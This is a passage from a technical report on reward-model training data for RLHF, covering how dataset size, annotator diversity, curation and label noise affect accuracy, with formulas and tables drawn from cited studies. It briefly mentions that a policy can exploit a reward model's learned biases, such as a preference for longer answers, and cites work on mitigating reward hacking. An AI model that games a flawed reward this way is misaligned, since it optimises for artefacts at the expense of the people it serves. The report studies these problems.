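Collecting eight times as many solutions to the same questions provides only 2.3 times as much information, whereas the information grows in proportion to the number of questions. Even a modest correlation between solutions to the same question would therefore produce the pattern Hou and colleagues found. They labeled each solution by whether it reached the right answer instead of comparing pairs, so the size of the effect may differ for human preferences.

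The same issue affects how to read the curve in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. Its datasets have 300 comparisons per prompt, so the smallest, with 600 comparisons, covers two prompts, and the largest, with 300,000, covers 1,000. If comparisons on the same prompt had a correlation of 0.1, those 300,000 would be worth about 9,700 independent ones. A developer who collects one comparison per prompt might gain quite a different amount from adding more.

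Variety among the people giving feedback seems to help too. *WildReward* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) trained reward models on 186,000 chatbot responses, which a language model had sorted by how satisfied the user's next message sounded. It compared two series of datasets with matching sizes, one with ten times as many users as the other. Accuracy generally rose with the amount of data, and at each size the reward model trained on more users did better. More users probably also means more varied prompts, so we can't tell from this experiment which of the two helped.

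### Pairs that are hard to tell apart

Comparisons become harder to judge as policies improve, which would explain why Anthropic's final reward model was 74% accurate on pairs from the earliest policy but 67% accurate on pairs from the latest policies.

Each label is less informative when annotators are more evenly split. If we assume that the reward model orders every pair correctly, its accuracy equals the share of annotators who choose the better response. A majority vote on a pair that splits annotators 67 to 33 needs about 2.3 times as many votes to be as reliable as one on a pair that splits them 74 to 26. A reward model pools evidence across similar pairs instead of taking votes on one, but closer pairs still require more labels, so its developer would need over twice as many labels on responses from the later policies to learn their ordering as reliably.

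Anthropic's researchers saw a related decline in accuracy as they raised the minimum score that both responses in a test pair had to exceed. They gave three reasons: sophisticated answers may take more ability to tell apart, the training data has few excellent answers, and two excellent answers tend to have similar scores. More labels on excellent answers would fix the shortage of examples, but they would help less with telling sophisticated answers apart, which may require a more capable reward model. They would not help with real near-ties, which limit accuracy however much data there is.

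Pairs can also be too easy. Once a reward model gives the right response a 99% probability, another label favoring that response barely changes the scores. Nvidia's *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) generated pairs in which a stronger language model wrote the bad response and a weaker one wrote the good response. One method was to give the stronger model a slightly off-topic prompt, so that it wrote a fluent answer to the wrong question. The paper argues that the reward model could otherwise separate the pairs too easily. The full dataset had 82,000 comparisons, fewer than Anthropic had for helpfulness in 2022.

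Shen and colleagues tested whether choosing pairs with more dissimilar responses helps. They used a small text-embedding model to select pairs with a similarity below 0.8, then compared them with a random sample of the same size. The dissimilar pairs often helped the 350-million-parameter reward model but made little difference to the larger ones. Perhaps the larger models could already detect differences that the embedding model missed. Text similarity is also a poor measure of difficulty, because two responses can be nearly identical in wording but very different in quality, for example when one gets a date wrong.

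### The size of the reward model

Larger reward models gained less from extra data in Shen and colleagues' experiments, but Nvidia researchers found the opposite on hard mathematics. In 2024 they trained mathematics reward models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters and tracked their accuracy during a single pass over the data. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, models of every size improved steadily. On three harder tests, which included university-level science and olympiad problems, the models with 14 and 32 billion parameters improved, while those with 0.5 and 1.5 billion barely did.

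These results are compatible if the benefit of more comparisons depends on how hard the test is for the model. On an easy test, a large model gets close to its maximum score after a few thousand comparisons, while a small one catches up slowly and so has a steeper curve. On a hard test, a small model can't follow the solutions even with more labels.

The kind of label may also explain part of the difference. Nvidia's labels came from comparing each final answer with a reference answer, so a perfect reward model could score 100%, apart from errors in the references and the checking software. The maximum accuracy on human preferences is lower because annotators disagree. A large reward model near that maximum has little left to gain, even if it would have kept improving on mathematics.

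### What 15 million forum votes improved

*WorldPM* has the widest range of tests. It trained each reward model for one pass over 15 million pairs, all from StackExchange, and measured the loss on test pairs. Where the loss follows a power law, each doubling of the data cuts it by about the same proportion.

| Kind of test | What the reward model has to do | Effect of more training pairs |
|---|---|---|
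| Adversarial | Reject a well-written answer that is wrong, incomplete or off-topic | Power-law fall in loss at every model size |
| Objective | Prefer the correct answer in mathematics, code, science or instruction following | Consistent fall for 72 billion parameters; weak fall on two tests and a rise on some harder ones for 7 billion; no improvement on any test for 1.5 billion |
| Subjective | Match the choices of website visitors, expert annotators or GPT-4 | Loss soon levelled off or rose |

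The results on objective tests fit Nvidia's, in that more data helped only models large enough for the task. The results on subjective tests are surprising, because reward models are meant to match people's choices.

*WorldPM* suggests that style may explain why more comparisons help on some datasets and not others. Early in training, its reward model correctly ordered 82% of the pairs in which voters had preferred the longer answer, but only 57% of those in which they had preferred the shorter one, because it had learned that longer answers usually win. With more data, accuracy on the first group stayed about the same, while accuracy on the second rose with the logarithm of the number of pairs. Much of the later improvement therefore came from relying less on length. A reward model that stops favouring length will score lower on a test set whose labellers like long answers.

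To check whether style explained the result, the researchers adjusted the test scores for length and formatting. After the adjustment, the 72-billion-parameter model did better than the 7-billion one, but more training data still didn't improve the scores. The adjustment also made little difference on the expert-labelled test, where the loss had also failed to fall. Style can explain at most part of the result, and the researchers leave the rest as an open question.

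The choice of judge also affected when extra data stopped helping. The 72-billion-parameter reward model picked the best of 256 responses to each prompt, and two benchmarks with automated judges scored its picks. Results on AlpacaEval, which tends to favour longer responses, were best after 600,000 training pairs. On Arena Hard, whose judge is instructed to look for concise answers, they kept improving until 10 million.

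Data that doesn't directly improve accuracy on a test can still make later labels more useful. On a test with well-written but flawed answers, the 7-billion-parameter model reached 78.9% accuracy when fine-tuned on about 7,000 expert comparisons alone, and 86.6% when trained on the forum data first. A model trained on 800,000 other comparisons, without the forum data, reached 83.4%. On votes from Chatbot Arena, however, that model scored 66.2%, against 64.9% for the one trained on both the forum data and the expert comparisons.

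### Curation

Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, collected 40 million comparisons, mostly from public datasets, and trained their main reward models on a curated 26 million. To separate the effect of scale from that of curation, they used an early version of the collection with 16 million comparisons. Adding 12 million uncurated comparisons did not improve on a reward model trained on a seed set of about 80,000. At the rate OpenAI found for summaries, an increase from 80,000 to 12 million would have raised accuracy by about 8 points.

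With curated data, the average benchmark score kept rising as the dataset grew, and it rose most when the most data was added. An 8-billion-parameter model surpassed the best earlier open reward model, which had 70 billion parameters, after training on only 1.8% of the curated mixture (about 290,000 comparisons).

The curation had two stages. In the first, people checked a small set of comparisons under strict rules, using search engines and running code where necessary. Language models then labelled similar comparisons, with the human-checked ones as examples in their prompts. After each round, the team trained a reward model and selected new comparisons similar to the ones it got wrong. Eight rounds produced about 1 million comparisons. The second stage used no further human labels. If the best reward model so far agreed with a comparison's label, the comparison was kept. Otherwise, the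 language models decided.

Liu and colleagues also tested the parts of this process in the first round. Filtering by language models alone raised the average score by 0.1 points over the seed model, which could be chance. Human curation raised it by 2.3, and adding human-checked examples to the language models' prompts raised it by another 0.9. In a separate test of the annotators' methods, those who saw only the conversation and the two responses raised the score from 71.0 to 71.4, while those with the full rules and tools raised it to 74.2. Chance differences among the three sets of comparisons in that test could account for up to 0.6 points, which is enough to explain the gain of 0.4 but not the gain of 3.2.

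When Liu and colleagues reversed the labels on comparisons they had discarded and added them to the 26 million they had kept, the average score of their best model rose from 85.8 to 88.6. Random labels would have taught the model nothing when reversed, so the discarded labels must have been wrong more often than right, at least by the standard of these benchmarks. If all 14 million discarded labels were wrong and all 26 million kept labels were right, the original collection had a noise rate of 35%.

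Some of those discarded labels may have recorded real but unusual tastes. A filter that keeps only labels the current reward model already predicts will tend to remove those from people who disagree with the majority. This does little harm when a question has a right answer, as many benchmark questions do, but for matters of taste it could make a reward model look more accurate while it represents fewer people.

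Curation can have a large effect even when it changes very few labels. Peng and colleagues noticed that users often complained when a chatbot rightly refused a dangerous request, and that their method treated these complaints as evidence of a bad response. They corrected about 572 such cases, or 0.3% of the dataset. The correction raised the share of test pairs in which their 4-billion-parameter reward model preferred the proper refusal from 28.5% to 90.4%. It also lowered accuracy from 97.0% to 72.0% on harmless requests that deserved an answer.

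## What wrong labels do to a reward model

Liu and colleagues removed 14 million of their 40 million comparisons, and most of the labels they removed were probably wrong. A developer who can't do that much checking needs to know how much harm wrong labels do, which depends mostly on whether the errors are random. Random errors make a reward model less certain and slow its learning, while errors in a consistent direction train it to predict preferences that people don't have.

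### Random flips

Take the two beach summaries again, and suppose annotators prefer A with probability p. Slips then reverse a share e of all labels at random. The dataset records a win for A when an annotator prefers A and makes no slip, or prefers B and slips. The recorded probability q is therefore

q = (1 − e)p + e(1 − p) = e + (1 − 2e)p

Subtracting one half from each side gives q − ½ = (1 − 2e)(p − ½). If e is below 0.5, q is on the same side of 50% as p, so a reward model trained on enough labels still scores the right summary higher, but by a smaller margin. For example, when the true gap is 1, p is 73%, but with e = 0.2, q is 64% and the learned gap falls to 0.57.

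When two responses are close in quality, labeling errors at rate e barely change the variance of the votes, but they multiply the better response's expected lead by 1 − 2e. The number of votes needed to detect a lead grows with the inverse square of its size, so each noisy label carries (1 − 2e)² as much information as a clean one.

| Noise rate e | Value of a label on a close pair | Labels needed to replace one clean label | Learned gap if the true gap is 1 | Learned gap if the true gap is 3 |
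|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 64% | 1.6 | 0.78 | 1.83 |
| 0.2 | 36% | 2.8 | 0.57 | 1.22 |
| 0.3 | 16% | 6.3 | 0.37 | 0.76 |
| 0.4 | 4% | 25 | 0.19 | 0.37 |

Wrong labels remove even more of a label's information on easier pairs. At a true gap of 3 and e = 0.2, a noisy label carries only about 9% of the information in a clean one. A few labels are still enough to establish which response in such a pair is better. The flips mostly make it harder to estimate how much better it is.

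When flips come from separate sources, their 1 − 2e factors multiply. If 20% of a dataset's labels are already wrong and a researcher flips a random 30% of all the labels, the combined factor is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, which corresponds to a noise rate of 38%. Most experiments on noise start from real human labels, so their true noise rates are higher than the stated ones, even in the "0% noise" condition.

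If random flips only removed information, they would lower accuracy only slightly. At e = 0.3, a dataset is as informative as a clean one about a sixth its size, which is 2.6 doublings less data. At OpenAI's rate of accuracy gain per doubling for summaries, that would lower accuracy by 2.9 points.

### Errors that lean one way

Suppose a share s of the labels comes from annotators who skim and always pick the longer summary. A shorter but better summary then wins with probability (1 − s)p, and the reward model learns to prefer the longer one when this probability is below 50%. With s = 0.1, this happens whenever the shorter summary is better by a gap of less than 0.22. With s = 0.3, it happens for gaps of up to 0.92. Random flips at the same rates would not reverse the order of any pair.

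When annotators are biased toward the worse response, collecting more labels from them only increases the reward model's confidence in the wrong ranking. Held-out comparisons from the same annotators won't reveal the problem, because they contain the same bias.

The average noise rate can hide this kind of error. Suppose 10% of pairs include a long summary with a false detail, and annotators mislabel 70% of those pairs but only 3% of the rest. The overall noise rate is about 10%, which would be fairly harmless if the errors were random. But the reward model learns the wrong order on that 10% of pairs, and a policy can exploit this.

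Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026) measured such a bias in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*. They trained a standard 2-billion-parameter reward model on 40,000 comparisons and tested it on pairs in which the worse response was deliberately longer and better formatted. The model's scores had a correlation of 0.49 with response length, and it ordered only 33.6% of the pairs correctly, far below chance. Correct training labels could also produce this bias if the longer responses in the training data were better on average.

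### Flipping labels in real datasets

Shen and colleagues swapped the chosen and rejected responses in randomly selected pairs from their four public datasets. With 30% of labels flipped, their reward models kept between 78.9% (a 7-billion-parameter model trained on HH-RLHF) and 95.4% of their peak accuracy. Models trained on UltraFeedback and LMSYS kept the most, at least 92% in every case. On RewardBench, accuracy on the chat and safety questions barely changed until 40% of the labels were wrong. Most of the models did too badly on the harder chat and reasoning questions for noise to make a visible difference. Shen and colleagues concluded that all four datasets are extremely robust to noise.

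Reporting results relative to peak accuracy understates the loss, because guessing already gives 50%. A fall from 70% to 63% keeps 90% of the accuracy but loses 35% of the model's advantage over guessing. If the peak was 70%, the best of these results corresponds to a fall to 66.8%, and this 3.2-point loss is close to the 2.9 points expected from lost information alone. The worst corresponds to a fall to 55.2%, which leaves about a quarter of the advantage.

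Zhang, Jing and colleagues (2025) later got similar numbers in *Two Minds Better Than One* but described them quite differently, calling the decline in accuracy notable. They flipped 20% and 40% of the labels in three datasets and trained 3-billion-parameter reward models on the results. On UltraFeedback, accuracy fell from 72.6% to 67.3% at 20% noise and 62.6% at 40%. At 20% noise, the model kept 93% of its accuracy, much like the models in the earlier test, but lost 24% of its advantage over guessing.

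Shen and colleagues also suggest that better datasets can tolerate more noise, but the results of Zhang and colleagues don't support this. Their most carefully curated dataset, Skywork-Reward, gave the highest RewardBench score without flipped labels (83.9%) and suffered the largest drop, to 60.6% with 40% of labels flipped. The model trained on HH-RLHF started at 66.5% and lost only about 2 points. That small drop may be due more to the low starting score than to the dataset's tolerance for noise, because the accuracy of a reward model that is barely better than guessing can't fall much before it reaches chance.

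Flipping labels also moved the reward models' confidence towards 50%, as the formula for q predicts. Shen and colleagues found this across datasets and model sizes, and confidence moved fastest for HH-RLHF and LMSYS. They take this as a hint that the HH-RLHF labels were noisier to begin with. Accuracy doesn't show the change because a 51% preference for the right response counts the same as a 95% one.

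Flipping 30% of UltraFeedback's labels improved calibration on RewardBench, reducing the average gap between predicted and actual success from 0.183 to 0.086. The original model was overconfident on unfamiliar questions, and the noise happened to reduce that overconfidence. Better calibration does not necessarily make a reward model more useful, because a model that gives every pair a probability of 50% is perfectly calibrated when the two responses appear in random order, yet it cannot tell which response is better.

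Smaller reward gaps also weaken the reward relative to a KL penalty. If flipped labels shrink a pair's gap from 1 to 0.37 and β stays the same, the effect on that pair is the same as making the penalty 2.7 times stronger.

### Labels redrawn at random

A reported "corruption rate" is not always the share of labels that were flipped. In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter reward model on ratings with seven levels, from −3 (significantly worse) to +3 (significantly better). To add random noise, they replaced a share of the ratings with a uniform draw from the seven levels. If the original rating favoured one response, the new one favours the other with probability 3/7, records a tie with probability 1/7 and otherwise favours the same response. So 25% corruption reverses only about 11% of the labels. Counting a tie as half a reversal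 gives an equivalent noise rate of 12.5%.

| Ratings redrawn | Labels reversed | RewardBench accuracy | Share of the original advantage over chance | RM-Bench accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 84.3% | 100% | 65.4% |
| 25% | 11% | 80.4% | 89% | 65.5% |
| 50% | 21% | 75.7% | 75% | 62.9% |
| 75% | 32% | 72.2% | 65% | 59.7% |
| 100% | 43% | 53.2% | 9% | 45.2% |

At "75% corruption", about a third of the labels were wrong. The result would be very surprising if 75% had been flipped, because a reward model trained on those labels should learn to prefer the worse response.

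Afsharrad and colleagues also tried moving ratings one level up or down. This can turn a slight preference into a tie, but it never reverses one. RewardBench accuracy stayed between 80.8% and 84.6%, and the highest score came from the model trained with every rating shifted. Annotators who are consistently too harsh or too generous therefore seem to do little harm, at least when the model learns where the boundaries between levels are.

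The scores also varied by 3.8 points across the shifted ratings, with no clear relation to the amount of shifting, which gives an idea of how much they vary by chance. The fall from 84.3% to 80.4% at 25% random corruption is about the same size, so it alone is weak evidence of harm. The steady decline at higher rates is more convincing.

Accuracy fell most on difficult questions. With 75% of ratings redrawn, it fell from 94.1% to 87.2% on RewardBench's ordinary chat questions and from 72.8% to 54.8%, not far above guessing, on its harder ones. One would expect this if close pairs need many labels and noise leaves each label with a small fraction of its value.

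### Memorising wrong labels

The formula for q assumes that a reward model must fit one gap to many similar pairs. But most datasets have only one label per pair, so a large enough model can learn the general pattern and then memorise the exceptions, including the wrong labels.

The logistic loss encourages this. Suppose a fifth of the labels on some obviously unequal pairs are wrong, and the reward model has reached a gap of 3 on all of them. Each right label contributes a gradient of magnitude 0.05 with respect to the gap, and each wrong one contributes 0.95 in the opposite direction. The wrong labels' total gradient is therefore five times as large as the right labels', even though they are outnumbered four to one. If the model can't distinguish the wrongly labelled pairs from the others, training shrinks the gap to 1.39, where the gradients cancel. If it can distinguish individual pairs,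 it lowers the loss further by reversing the gap on each wrongly labelled one, and what it learns by doing this may affect how it scores new responses.

Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, found signs of memorisation on HH-RLHF. Accuracy on held-out human labels peaked after about 4,500 training steps and then declined. At their listed batch size of 32, this is roughly 144,000 comparisons, or a little less than one pass over their training set. By about 10,000 steps, most of the reward model's predicted probabilities were close to 0 or 1, which is far too confident given how often annotators disagree. The timing of the peak fits Anthropic's and Meta's decisions to stop after one epoch. Memorisation is also far from complete at that stage. The averaged scores of ten reward models still contradicted about 25% of the labels those models had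 trained on.

Wang and colleagues also relabelled the held-out pairs with GPT-4. The standard reward model was more accurate than versions trained on corrected labels when tested on the original human labels, but its accuracy fluctuated much more on the GPT-4 labels. They conclude that it had overfitted to noise in the human labels. It could also have learned real human tastes that GPT-4 doesn't share. Deciding between these explanations would require rechecking the disputed pairs by hand.

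### Noise on hard pairs

People make more mistakes on pairs with subtle differences, whereas random flips are equally likely on every pair. Suppose half of the pairs are easy, with a noise rate of 2%, and half are hard, with a rate of 38%, for an average of 20%. By the (1 − 2e)² rule, a label on a hard pair is worth 5.8% of a clean one, so it takes 17 of them to replace one clean label. If the noise were a uniform 20%, it would take 2.8. An experiment with random flips would therefore underestimate how much data it takes for a reward model to learn the hard distinctions.

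It is also difficult to measure such noise. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, ran a program that flags suspicious labels on several public datasets. It flagged 1.4% of the labels in PKU-SafeRLHF, 39% in HH-RLHF and 48% in a dataset built from Reddit votes. If 48% of labels really were random errors, the dataset would contain almost no information. A program like this probably counts many near-ties as mistakes, along with tastes that differ from the majority's. (The next part of the report takes up what agreement between annotators can add.)

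### Changing the loss

A developer can keep every label and train in a way that limits the damage. Label smoothing replaces the usual loss with a weighted mixture:

loss = −(1 − α) log P(chosen preferred) − α log P(rejected preferred)

With α = 0.1, the loss is lowest when the reward model gives the chosen response a 90% probability, which is a reward gap of 2.2. Widening the gap beyond that raises the loss, which removes much of the incentive to memorise. But smoothing shrinks the gaps further instead of undoing the effect of flips, because its loss equals the average loss from flipping another 10% of labels at random.

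Wang and colleagues found that smoothing helped most on the tenth of HH-RLHF with the clearest preferences. On those pairs, the ordinary loss quickly approached 0 and the model picked up superficial patterns. Smoothing limits large gaps between scores, so it did almost nothing for pairs with nearly equal scores.

Loss correction aims to recover the original gaps. If ℓ(label) is the ordinary loss for the recorded label and ℓ(opposite) is the loss for its reverse, the corrected loss is

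[(1 − e) ℓ(label) − e ℓ(opposite)] / (1 − 2e)

Averaged over random flips, the terms for the wrong answer cancel, leaving the ordinary loss on clean labels. The correction needs an estimate of e, and it can't restore lost information. At a gap of 0, it multiplies the pull of every label by 1 / (1 − 2e), which is 1.7 at e = 0.2 and 5 at e = 0.4, so the random scatter grows too. It also rewards memorisation more, because the subtracted term lets the corrected loss keep falling without limit as the model widens the gap in the direction of each recorded label.

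Another correction accounts for noise in the prediction by fitting e + (1 − 2e)P to the labels instead of P. Christiano and colleagues used this approach, assuming that people sometimes answer at random. It reduces the influence of labels that appear wrong. At e = 0.2, a label that contradicts a reward gap of 3 produces a gradient of magnitude 0.12 with respect to that gap, compared with 0.95 under the ordinary loss.

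Zhang and colleagues compared smoothing and the subtractive correction with their own filtering method, which trains two reward models at the same time. Each model trains on the pairs for which the other has the lowest loss. The table gives average accuracy over five tests.

| Labels flipped | Ordinary loss | Label smoothing | Loss correction | Two-model filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 72.6% | 72.6% | 74.1% | 76.9% |
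| 20% | 67.8% | 69.9% | 70.0% | 74.2% |
| 40% | 62.8% | 61.9% | 62.3% | 68.2% |

Smoothing and correction each recovered about 2 of the nearly 5 points lost at 20% noise, but at 40% neither beat the ordinary loss. The correction was designed for exactly this kind of noise, so its failure at 40% suggests that scatter or memorisation outweighed the benefit. Both methods would probably do worse on real errors, which don't occur at a single known rate.

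There is little evidence that smoothing helps when no noise is added. Duan and colleagues compared it with the ordinary loss using two small models, two dataset sizes and four tests. Smoothing scored higher in seven of the sixteen comparisons, lower in seven and the same in two. Their own method, which makes the reward a sum of a few non-negative factors, held up better as they added noise. With 40% noise, it beat the standard model by up to 16.7% and roughly matched a standard model trained with 10% to 20% noise.

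Pan and colleagues tested the correction that builds label noise into the prediction. They report squared error rather than pairwise accuracy because their reward models predicted a score for each response instead of choosing between two. With 20% of labels flipped, the correction reduced the error on PKU-SafeRLHF from 0.089 to 0.083, while a filter that drops labels out of line with those of similar responses reduced it to 0.057. With the filter, raising the noise rate from 5% to 20% increased the error only from 0.052 to 0.057. The models were small networks built on top of an existing reward model, so much of the necessary knowledge was in place before training began.

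### Should a developer filter?

Filtering did better than changing the loss in both comparisons, and a rough calculation shows why it can. With 40% of labels flipped, Zhang and colleagues found that 78% of the labels were wrong among the 40% of pairs on which an ordinary reward model had the highest loss. Dropping all those pairs would cut the noise rate of the remaining data to about 15%. By the (1 − 2e)² rule, the smaller dataset would be as useful as a clean dataset 30% of the original size, compared with 4% before filtering. Reversing the suspicious labels instead of dropping them would leave a noise rate of about 18% and raise the 30% to 42%. These figures are optimistic because the wrong labels that filtering misses are not random; they are the ones that fit the reward model's predictions best.

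A reward model that filters its own data can also reinforce its mistakes. On HH-RLHF with 40% of labels flipped, ordinary training reached 64.4% on RewardBench. A single model that dropped the pairs on which its own loss was high reached 67.6%, while one that kept every pair but trained on the easy ones first reached 71.5%. The two-model version reached 74.4%.

Evidence is mixed on whether filtering real labels helps. Stiennon and colleagues report that filtering their summary comparisons generally made the reward model less accurate. Labels that annotators gave with low confidence were less useful than confident ones, but including them was still better than omitting them. Leaving out labels from the workers who agreed least with the researchers did not help either.

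Wang and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion on HH-RLHF. They ranked the training pairs by how far the labelled winner outscored the loser, averaged across their ten reward models, then split the pairs into tenths and trained a new reward model on each tenth alone. Models trained on the two lowest tenths did worse than guessing on held-out pairs, and those trained on the next two did about as well as guessing. Reversing the labels in the two lowest tenths made those pairs useful training data.

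The two teams were selecting different kinds of labels. An annotator who reports low confidence, or who often disagrees with a researcher, is still right more often than not. Even the least proficient workers agreed with OpenAI's researchers on about 65% of the hardest comparisons. Wang and colleagues instead picked out labels that contradicted what ten models had learned from the rest of the data. In the 500 held-out pairs that ranked lowest by the same measure, GPT-4 agreed with only 16% of the human labels. If GPT-4 was right, reversing those labels would leave a noise rate of 16%. A developer who knows that a label is reliably wrong can learn as much from it as from one that is reliably right. Labels are nearly useless when the average gap is near zero. GPT-4 agreed with 54% of those, which makes each worth less than 1% of a clean label. In one such pair, both replies to a request for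 help with a running routine just asked what kind the user wanted.

Even labels that are right more often than not can make an unweighted vote on close pairs less reliable, because they add random variation as well as signal. As a rough rule, adding a small group of such labels helps only if 1 − 2e, where e is the error rate, is more than half as large for them as for the existing labels. Agreement with researchers averaged 73% across OpenAI's dataset, which gives a value of 0.46 if we treat the researchers as correct. New labels would then help if they agreed with researchers more than about 61.5% of the time (a value above 0.23). Even the 65% group is above this threshold, so it makes sense that removing low-confidence labels or weaker workers did not help.

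Whether correcting labels appears to help also depends on the test. When tested on the original human labels, Wang and colleagues' standard reward model outscored the versions trained on the full dataset with corrected labels. Stiennon and colleagues also tested on human labels but kept only confident ones. Neither team found that cleaning the whole dataset improved accuracy on human labels. Wang and colleagues saw a benefit on HH-RLHF when they trained on the worst tenths alone or used GPT-4 as the judge.

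Relabelling can also cause a problem that pairwise accuracy doesn't measure. The Bradley-Terry model needs the minority's choices to estimate the size of the reward gap between two responses. A filter that removes or reverses every label that contradicts the reward model turns a 73-to-27 split into a unanimous one. The responses stay in the right order, but nothing in the data stops the gap from growing. In the experiments on HH-RLHF, predicted probabilities moved to the extremes in about 5,000 steps with relabelled data, compared with 10,000 with the original labels.

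Filters also have trouble with errors that are biased in one direction. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that their filter may fail when the patterns in wrong labels resemble the regular patterns in correct ones. If enough annotators pick the longer summary without reading it, the reward model learns to prefer longer summaries, and the labels from careful annotators who chose the shorter one look suspicious.

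## Annotator disagreement and the value of repeated labels

Instead of filtering labels, a developer can pay a second person to label the same pairs. If annotators make mistakes independently, the developer can estimate the noise rate from how often two of them agree.

### From an agreement rate to a noise rate

Suppose one response in each pair is better and every annotator picks the worse one at rate e. Two annotators agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their agreement rate is

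a = (1 − e)² + e²

This rearranges to (1 − 2e)² = 2a − 1. The left side is the value of a noisy label relative to a clean one, so the agreement rate a determines that value. In the training data of Stiennon and colleagues, labelers agreed with each other 72% of the time. Each label was therefore worth about 44% of a clean one, and e was about 17%.

Majority votes provide a test of this estimate. At e = 0.17, the majority of three labelers is wrong 7.5% of the time and should agree with a fourth, equally noisy judge 78% of the time. Stiennon and colleagues found that taking the majority of three raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77% on pairs that had enough labels.

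They also report, for four sets of summaries, how often two labelers agreed and how often one labeler agreed with the majority of at least three others. The first rate predicts the second:

| Summaries compared | Two labelers agree | Implied e | Predicted agreement with a majority of three | Observed (± standard error) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit, small supervised model | 68.6% | 20% | 74.4% | 74.4% ± 2.0 |
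| Reddit, larger supervised model | 70.8% | 18% | 76.9% | 73.1% ± 2.9 |
| Reddit, policy trained with human feedback | 60.4% | 27% | 64.5% | 66.0% ± 7.6 |
| News articles | 66.9% | 21% | 72.5% | 74.5% ± 6.8 |

The method does well here, although the last two standard errors are too large for those rows to count as much of a test.

### The ceiling on measured accuracy

A reward model's accuracy can exceed the rate at which two labelers agree, though that rate is often mistaken for the upper limit. A perfect reward model matches a label whenever the label is right, so its accuracy would be 1 − e, where e is the labelers' error rate. That is 83% when two labelers agree 72% of the time. The agreement rate is lower because both labelers make errors.

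On the news summaries, the 6.7-billion-parameter reward model of Stiennon and colleagues agreed with labelers 66.5% of the time, while two labelers agreed with each other 66.9% of the time. The model therefore did about as well as one labeler, whereas a perfect model would have agreed with them about 79% of the time. On two of the Reddit sets, the reward model agreed with labelers slightly more often than they agreed with each other (70.8% against 68.6%, and 62.3% against 60.4%). Those differences are within sampling error, but a better model could widen them.

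The ceiling on measured accuracy is lower if some pairs are much harder than others. In the extreme case, labelers choose at random on 56% of pairs and are unanimous on the rest. Two labelers still agree 72% of the time, but a perfect reward model also scores only 72%. For any other mix of easy and hard pairs with the same agreement rate, the ceiling is between 72% and 83%, so it is never below the agreement rate.

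The gain from majority voting helps locate the ceiling within that range. Voting would add nothing in the extreme case and about 6 points if every pair were equally noisy. The observed gain was 5 points, which is roughly what voting would add if half the pairs had 10% noise and half had 26%. The ceiling would then be 82%.

### One pair three times, or three pairs once

A developer with money for three labels can label one pair three times and take the majority, or label three different pairs once each. The table uses the (1 − 2e)² rule to convert each option into an equivalent number of clean labels.

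| Noise rate e | Agreement rate | Three pairs, one label each | One pair, majority of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 82% | 1.92 | 0.89 |
| 0.17 | 72% | 1.32 | 0.72 |
| 0.30 | 58% | 0.48 | 0.32 |
| 0.40 | 52% | 0.12 | 0.09 |

By this rule, the majority of three labels on one pair is never worth more than 2.25 single labels, so labeling three separate pairs once each is worth more at every noise rate. New pairs can also bring new prompts, which helped more than repeated prompts in Hou and colleagues' mathematics experiments.

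Stiennon and colleagues knew that a majority vote among labelers would be more reliable, but they usually collected one label per comparison so they could cover as many comparisons as possible. They drew 10% to 20% of each labeler's questions from a shared pool, which let them measure agreement and give feedback. Such a pool can be small, since labelling 1,000 pairs twice gives a standard error of about one percentage point on the label error rate e.

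A developer who wants majority votes can get them with fewer labels by asking a third annotator only when the first two disagree. If two annotators agree on 72% of pairs, this takes an average of 2.28 labels per pair instead of 3 and gives the same majority. Each label is then worth 0.32 of a noise-free label, still less than the 0.44 from a single label on a new pair.

All of this assumes that new pairs cost nothing to produce. That is nearly true when a language model writes two short answers to an existing prompt, but not when an expert has to write the prompt or each response takes hours of computation. At 17% noise, taking the majority of three labels per pair is a better use of the budget than labeling more pairs once each if producing a pair costs more than about 2.1 times as much as a label.

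Bertram, Fürnkranz and Müller (2022), in *Quantity vs Quality*, studied the same choice outside preference learning. They added noise to the labels of MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and split a fixed budget between labelling new images and relabelling old ones. Repeated labels became more valuable relative to new images as the noise increased. The table shows the same trend: a majority vote of three labels on one pair is worth 46% as much as single labels on three pairs at e = 0.1, and 73% as much at e = 0.4. Their classifier also got worse when too many labels were wrong. The (1 − 2e)² rule assumes that the model learns efficiently from every label, so it may overvalue single labels at high noise.

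Developers who have several labels per pair must decide whether to train on the majority label or on every label. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang and colleagues tried both on MultiPref and HelpSteer2, which have three to five annotators per pair. On MultiPref, accuracy was 66.3% with majority labels and 64.8% with all labels. On HelpSteer2, it was 68.3% with majority labels and 67.8% with all labels. They tested on only 500 pairs from each dataset, so these differences could easily be due to chance.

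The choice of labels had a clearer effect on confidence. On MultiPref pairs where no annotator opposed the majority, the model trained on majority votes gave its preferred response an average probability of 79%, against 67% for the model trained on all labels. A majority vote records a 3-to-1 split as if it were unanimous, so it exaggerates the gap between the two responses, much as relabelling does.

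### Repeated labels in test sets

Repeated labels are more useful in test sets than in training sets. If single labels have 17% noise, a reward model that orders 90% of pairs correctly would score only 77% against them, but 84% against the majority of three labels. Adding two labels to each of 1,000 test pairs takes 2,000 labels, about 3% of the number in OpenAI's training set for summaries, and the developer can reuse the test set for every later model.

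Keeping only the pairs on which all three annotators agree would leave 58% of the test set, with a noise rate below 1%. Reward models would score higher on this subset partly because its pairs are easier. If the developer only wants to know which of two reward models is better, labeling more pairs once each is still more efficient, by the same arithmetic. Repeated labels are useful for estimating accuracy itself and for finding out which pairs people find hard.

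*Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026) had five people label each conversation turn, and all five agreed on about a quarter of the turns. In a two-way version of the task, an automated judge matched the winning label 93% of the time when all five people agreed, 80% when three or four did, and 76% when only two did. The judge may have found the contested turns harder, or the winning labels on those turns may have been wrong more often.

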